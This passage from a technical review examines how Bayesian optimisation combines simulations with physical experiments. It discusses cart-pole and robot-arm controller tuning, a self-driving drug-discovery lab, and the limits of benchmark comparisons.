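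That comparison mainly shows the value of knowing the simulator. The network had trained on thousands of simulated cells, while the Bayesian optimiser started with no knowledge of the biology. A closer comparison would give the Bayesian optimiser access to the simulator as an information source.

In a harder task, the network had to design a gene circuit that oscillates at a target frequency. The oscillations come from three genes that repress one another in a ring. Four parameters were unknown, and molecular noise made repeated runs of the same design differ. The average result improved with each experiment, but some final designs still missed the target.

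Kobiela and colleagues drew the test parameters from the same prior as the training parameters, so the simulator was exactly right for some setting of its parameters and the discrepancy δ(x) was zero by construction. On the simple machine from the earlier examples, a network trained this way might infer a lower efficiency when the real cause is friction, and keep planning on that basis. The study shows that a policy can handle unknown parameters well with at most five experiments, but it leaves misspecification to future work.

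### What replayed data leave out

In the chemistry benchmarks, testing a molecule means looking up its measured value in a table. The table contains only molecules that somebody managed to make and measure. A real search may choose a molecule that nobody can synthesise, or one that breaks down before the assay, and the designer then pays for the attempt without getting a reading. A lookup also returns the same value every time, so these benchmarks can't show when to repeat a noisy test.

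Results arrive instantly in a benchmark, so the optimiser can use each one before choosing the next evaluation. If a laboratory test takes three weeks, a designer may have to start several at once or keep simulating while she waits. Costs are also simpler in benchmarks than in practice. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues set the cost ratio for solvation energy at 0.1 from a rough estimate of the effort involved, and each source's cost is the same for every design.

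Roussel, Edelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics*, describe the problems an optimiser faces on a real particle accelerator. The noise can change with the settings. Components drift over timescales from under a millisecond to hours, and a momentary fault can produce a reading unrelated to the design. Magnets retain traces of earlier settings, so a test's result may depend on the previous test. Some settings can damage the machine, and the operators may not know the safe limits beforehand. A standard benchmark function has none of these features, so an optimiser can try extreme settings in any order without consequences.

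Roussel and colleagues also give a simple formula for the total cost of a search:

T = N (E + D) + I

Here N is the number of steps, E is the cost of an evaluation, D is the cost of deciding what to evaluate next, and I is the cost of setting up the method. Most of the benchmark results above count only evaluations. For an engineer who will run ten tests on a single product, spending weeks connecting a simulator to an optimiser may cost more than the tests this saves. An engineer who will tune a hundred similar machines can spread that cost over all of them.

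An engineer with a new simulator doesn't know in advance how good a proxy it is. The benchmark designers could choose their proxy's quality, or calculate it from data outside the budget. They also set the budgets with hindsight. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues chose budgets large enough for tests alone to reach a low regret. The engineer has to pay for tests to find out whether her simulator resembles the good proxies or the degraded one, and she may run out of money before she can tell.

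## Trials on physical equipment

Trials on real machines show how much a simulator helps when every test takes time and some tests fail. Marco and colleagues ran an early trial on their motorised cart, using their entropy rule to choose at each step between a simulation and a physical test.

### Balancing a pole on a cart

The cart's controller sets the motor voltage from four readings: the cart's position, the pole's angle and how fast each is changing. It multiplies each reading by a gain. Marco and colleagues calculated the gains with a standard method that uses a simplified model of the machine and a set of penalties. They tuned two of these penalties, one on the cart's distance from the centre and one on the motor voltage, varying each over four or five powers of ten.

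In each evaluation, a controller balanced the pole for 30 seconds, either on the rig or in the manufacturer's simulator. The cost rose with the deviations and the voltage, so lower is better in this trial. A controller that broke a safety limit received a fixed cost of 0.06 on the rig or 0.04 in the simulator. A default controller held the pole up between tests, which let the rig run unattended.

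In the run that Marco and colleagues describe step by step, the algorithm began with nine simulations, which identified regions of unstable controllers without a failure on the physical equipment. It selected a physical test at step 10, returned to the simulator for three steps, selected another physical test at step 14 and then stopped. A final test of the chosen controller gave a cost of 0.0194.

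The prior helps explain this timing. It gives the simulated cost a variance of 0.000016 and the simulator's error a variance of 0.000384, so the error accounts for 96 per cent of the total. Initially, a 1-second simulation reduces the variance at a design by 0.000016. A 30-second test reduces it by almost the full 0.0004, or about 0.000013 per second. Simulation is therefore only slightly ahead, and it falls behind once earlier simulations have covered similar designs. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the entropy rule does not measure variance at a single design.

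The prior probably understated how informative the simulator could be. Its mean for the simulated cost was 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The final controller had a cost of 0.0194 on the rig, and simulated costs were systematically lower than real ones, so a good controller's simulated cost was probably more than five standard deviations below the prior mean. The simulations must have moved the estimates much further than the algorithm predicted when planning them.

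Marco and colleagues ran this method ten times, and ran a version that could only use physical tests another ten times:

| Average per run | Simulations and tests | Tests only |
|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Simulations | 11.9 | 0 |
| Effort, at 1 and 30 seconds each | 92.9 seconds | 105 seconds |
| Runs that failed to stabilise the pole | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The simulator reduced the number of tests by 23 per cent, but total effort fell by only about 12 per cent because the simulations also took time. The final controllers were 33 per cent better on average, though this figure includes the fixed cost of 0.06 for each failure. If every successful controller from either method had cost 0.027, the averages would have been 0.027 with the simulator and 0.040 without it, and the four failures would account for the entire 33 per cent difference. The main benefit may therefore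 have been fewer failures, with little or no improvement among the controllers that worked.

Ten runs are too few to measure that reliability well. If four of the twenty runs had been bound to fail whichever method they used, all four would have fallen in the same group by chance about 9 per cent of the time. A method that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed in ten runs out of ten about 6 per cent of the time. The result is reasonable evidence that the simulator helped on this rig, but it does not show that the method always finds a stable controller. Researchers would need around 30 runs of each method to reliably distinguish a 40 per cent failure rate from a 10 per cent one. Based on the effort that Marco and colleagues counted, 30 runs with physical tests alone would take less than an hour.

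The count also leaves out the initial experiments used to choose the kernel settings and the cost of a failure. Someone tuning many similar carts could reuse those settings, but someone tuning only one saves less than one test on average, so a single extra preparatory test would cancel the saving.

The settings may also have contributed to the failures. The prior mean for an untested controller was 0.06, the same as the cost of an unstable one, so a failed test leaves the estimates unchanged. Steady estimates are one of the two conditions for stopping. If the tests-only method used the same stopping rule, it could have stopped after a few failures without finding a controller that worked.

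### A robot arm with 24 settings

Marco and colleagues search the whole range of designs, which becomes impractical with many parameters. *Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (He, von Rohr and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a method that improves a single design step by step. In the experiment, a robot arm has to balance a pole while tracing a figure of eight with the pole's tip. An existing controller keeps the pole upright, and the algorithm tunes 24 weights that determine the arm's extra movements.

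A Gaussian process that predicts performance also predicts its slope, the rate at which performance changes as the weights change. The algorithm chooses evaluations that reduce its uncertainty about the slope at the current design, then takes a step in the direction of the steepest predicted rise. The question is how much data it needs before each step. If the slope cannot change by more than L per unit of distance, a step of length η in a direction with slope g raises performance by at least

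ηg − Lη²/2

The step is therefore an improvement whenever g is greater than Lη/2. If the estimate of g is m with a standard deviation of v, the probability of an improvement is at least

Φ((m − Lη/2) / v)

and the algorithm steps once this reaches 95 per cent. Suppose Lη/2 is 0.5. An estimated slope of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3 is just good enough. With an estimated slope of 0.6, the same uncertainty gives a probability of only 63 per cent, and the standard deviation would have to fall to 0.06 before the algorithm could step. Flat regions need much more data, and performance is usually flattest near the best design.

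The guarantee applies to one step at a time. If twelve independent steps each had exactly a 95 per cent chance of success, they would all succeed only 54 per cent of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the Gaussian process prior is correct. In simulated tasks where He and colleagues had to tune the prior by hand, a rival method eventually reached higher rewards on problems with 15 and 25 parameters. They attribute their method's weaker results to inaccurate settings.

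For every step, the algorithm starts with the simulator and switches to the robot when another simulation would reduce the uncertainty about the slope on the real robot by less than a threshold set by the user. The algorithm ignores the resources that simulations use, so unlike Marco and colleagues' rule, it never compares the resources needed for a simulation and a physical test. It can also take a step without any physical test if the simulations provide enough confidence.

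He and colleagues ran five trials with the simulator and five without it. They scaled the reward so that the starting design scores 0 and perfect tracking scores 1. The average numbers of robot tests were:

| Reward reached | Tests only | With the simulator | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 2 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 26 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 132 | 58 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 175 | 117 | 33% |

The simulator saved 74 tests in reaching a reward of 0.8, or about 25 minutes of robot movement at 20 seconds per test. It saved none between 0.8 and 0.9, which took 59 further tests with the simulator and 43 without it. The algorithm seems to have adapted to this, since it ran far fewer simulations after the eighth step. He and colleagues attribute the drop to flatter slopes, about which the simulator provided little information.

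They also tuned the weights using 200 simulations alone, but those weights performed poorly on the robot, even though they describe their simulator as sophisticated. Physical tests were therefore needed for this task. The cart trial did not show that physical tests were needed, because it had no simulation-only group.

In their prior, they trusted the simulator far more than Marco and colleagues did. By the formula they give, simulator error accounted for about 6 per cent of the variance in real performance, compared with 96 per cent for the cart. They set these values by hand as well. With five trials per method, the large saving at 0.8 is more convincing than the exact percentage. The result also comes from only one arm and one task.

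### Choosing experiments in a self-driving laboratory

A self-driving laboratory combines robots that make and measure samples with an algorithm that chooses the next experiment. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) reviews such laboratories, but many of its examples with more than one data source involve no laboratory work during the search. They combine a fast computation with a slow one, although a self-driving laboratory seems a natural place to let an algorithm choose between computation and testing.

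One experimental example used a metal film whose composition varies across its surface. The algorithm chose where to press a tiny probe into the film and for how long, favouring measurements that were informative for the time they took, including the time to move the stage and let the instrument settle. Every option was a physical measurement, however, so the algorithm did not choose between simulation and experiment.

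Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, describe the smooth combination of simulations and experiments as a feature of next-generation self-driving laboratories. Their algorithm can pause a sample after a cheap intermediate measurement and later either finish or abandon it. A solar-cell laboratory could use it to abandon cells with a poor first layer. They tested the method on benchmarks, not in a live laboratory.

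A search for drug molecules did let an algorithm choose between computation and real experiments. McDonald, Koscher and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules*, looked for molecules that block histone deacetylase, an enzyme that helps control which genes are active. Most existing inhibitors contain a chemical group that makes them hard to deliver, so the team excluded it. The algorithm had three ways to evaluate a molecule:

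- Docking, done by computer, was priced at 0.01.
- A quick assay of how much the molecule inhibits the enzyme at one concentration was priced at 0.2.
- A dose–response test, which measures inhibition at a series of concentrations, was priced at 1.

Each type of experiment had a time penalty based on how many evaluations the team could do in a week, with larger penalties for slower experiments. A Gaussian process predicted all three results from a molecule's structure. The algorithm then chose molecules and experiments by expected improvement, after dividing each experiment's uncertainty by its penalty. This made it possible for the algorithm to choose faster experiments such as docking, even though a docking score cannot itself improve on the best measured molecule.

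| | Docking | Quick assay | Dose–response test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3,385 | 261 chosen, 79 attempted, 40 made | None |
| Round 2 | 380 | 336 chosen, 106 attempted, 70 made | 8 chosen, 5 measured |

The algorithm moved from computation towards expensive tests without a fixed schedule. In round 2 it sent the molecule with the best docking score from round 1 to the quick assay, and the molecule inhibited the enzyme by only 11 per cent. Several related molecules also docked well but did poorly in the assay. This is an example of the optimizer's curse in a real search, and the assay revealed it for a fifth of the price of a dose–response test.

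The correlation between the different measurements was only 0.38, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.14. By Sabanza-Gil and colleagues' rule of thumb, such a proxy is too weak to use. Docking may still have been worth using because it cost a hundredth as much as a dose–response test. But McDonald and colleagues ran no rival method in the laboratory, so nobody knows how many assays a search without docking would have needed.

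They found several new inhibitors that work at concentrations below one micromolar, though none was as potent as trichostatin A, a natural inhibitor they used for comparison. The result shows that an algorithm can coordinate docking, robotic chemistry and manual tests well enough to find active molecules in a month. The evidence that the algorithm saves money comes from their comparisons on recorded and simulated data.

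### Does the algorithm need to choose?

In many projects, people decide when to stop simulating. Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2025) did so when they tuned a vehicle's controller in *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*. They ran all the simulations before testing settings on the real vehicle, because car makers already work in these two stages. Their statistical model combined both kinds of data, and the algorithm chose which setting to test next but could not return to the simulator.

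Zhao and colleagues report good control after very few real tests. Their trial supports the use of simulation data to guide physical tests. It provides no evidence on whether an algorithm should control the schedule.

The cart and robot trials both show that a simulator can help, but not how much of the benefit came from letting the algorithm decide when to use it. In the cart trial, Marco and colleagues argue that a simple two-stage schedule could not reproduce the way their algorithm alternated between sources. That may be true, but they compared the algorithm only with a method that had no simulator. The robot trial by He and colleagues added a simulation-only group, but it did not include a method that ran its simulations first and then learned from physical tests.

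McDonald and colleagues did make this comparison on recorded data. One of the methods they tested was the usual drug-discovery funnel, in which researchers dock many molecules, assay the best of them and run dose–response tests on the best of those. The flexible algorithm did better than the funnel when the cheap measurements were weakly or moderately related to the final one, but worse when the relationship was strong. An engineer who has good reason to trust her simulator may therefore lose little by simulating first and testing the best designs. She has more to gain from a flexible schedule if the simulator's accuracy varies unpredictably across designs.

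A fair physical trial would give both methods the same simulator, prior and budget, and vary only who sets the schedule. On the cart, this would have required ten more runs, each taking under two minutes of counted effort.

### Failed tests and unknown optima

Physical trials run into problems that a table of recorded results leaves out. In the first round of the drug search, the robots attempted fewer than a third of the molecules that the algorithm had chosen for the quick assay, because some had no workable recipe and the platform had room for only six plates of reactions. About half of the attempts failed. If a failed synthesis costs as much as a successful one, an assay priced at 0.2 cost about 0.4 per usable molecule in round 1 and 0.3 in round 2. An instrument also broke down during the month, though the other equipment kept working.

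Failures affect the value of a test as well as its price. One approach that Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe is to multiply the value of an experiment by the probability that it will produce a usable result:

adjusted value = a(x) × p(x)

where a(x) is the value from the acquisition function and p(x) is the estimated probability. If a successful test of design A is worth 0.40 points but has only a 50 per cent chance of producing a reading, it is worth 0.20. At a cost of 0.25, the engineer should not run it. This assumes that the failure itself teaches her nothing. Marco and colleagues' fixed cost for unstable controllers takes the opposite view and treats a failure as a bad result. That suits a cart that drops its pole, because the controller is to blame. It would be misleading for a molecule that nobody managed to make, which might have worked well.

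Researchers often choose equipment for convenience. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), which reviews 110 papers on tuning real hardware, notes that studies use easily accessible lab platforms mainly to show that a new method works on hardware in principle. Balancing a pole is a hard control problem, but the rig resets itself and a failure does little damage. Savings on such a rig may not carry over to equipment that takes a day to set up, where a designer could justify running many more simulations before each test.

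It is also hard to tell how good the final design is. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) includes a case study on superconductor manufacturing. The best possible design is unknown, so the paper judges each method by the measured performance of the design it recommends. The pole-tracing task is easier to judge because perfect tracking would have zero error, so a reward of 0.9 means the robot has removed 90 per cent of its initial cost. But perfect tracking may be physically impossible, and the best achievable reward is unknown.

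When the optimum is unknown, the reported benefit depends on where researchers stop the comparison. He and colleagues could have reported a saving of 92 per cent or 33 per cent from the same trials. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how much better self-driving laboratories perform than a reference method after the same number of experiments. The reported ratios vary by a factor of more than a hundred and tend to peak at 10 to 20 experiments per design parameter. For the cart's two parameters, that would be 20 to 40 tests, whereas Marco and colleagues' runs used about three. A designer who wants to apply a published saving to her own project should therefore check how many tests the researchers ran and how good a design they required.
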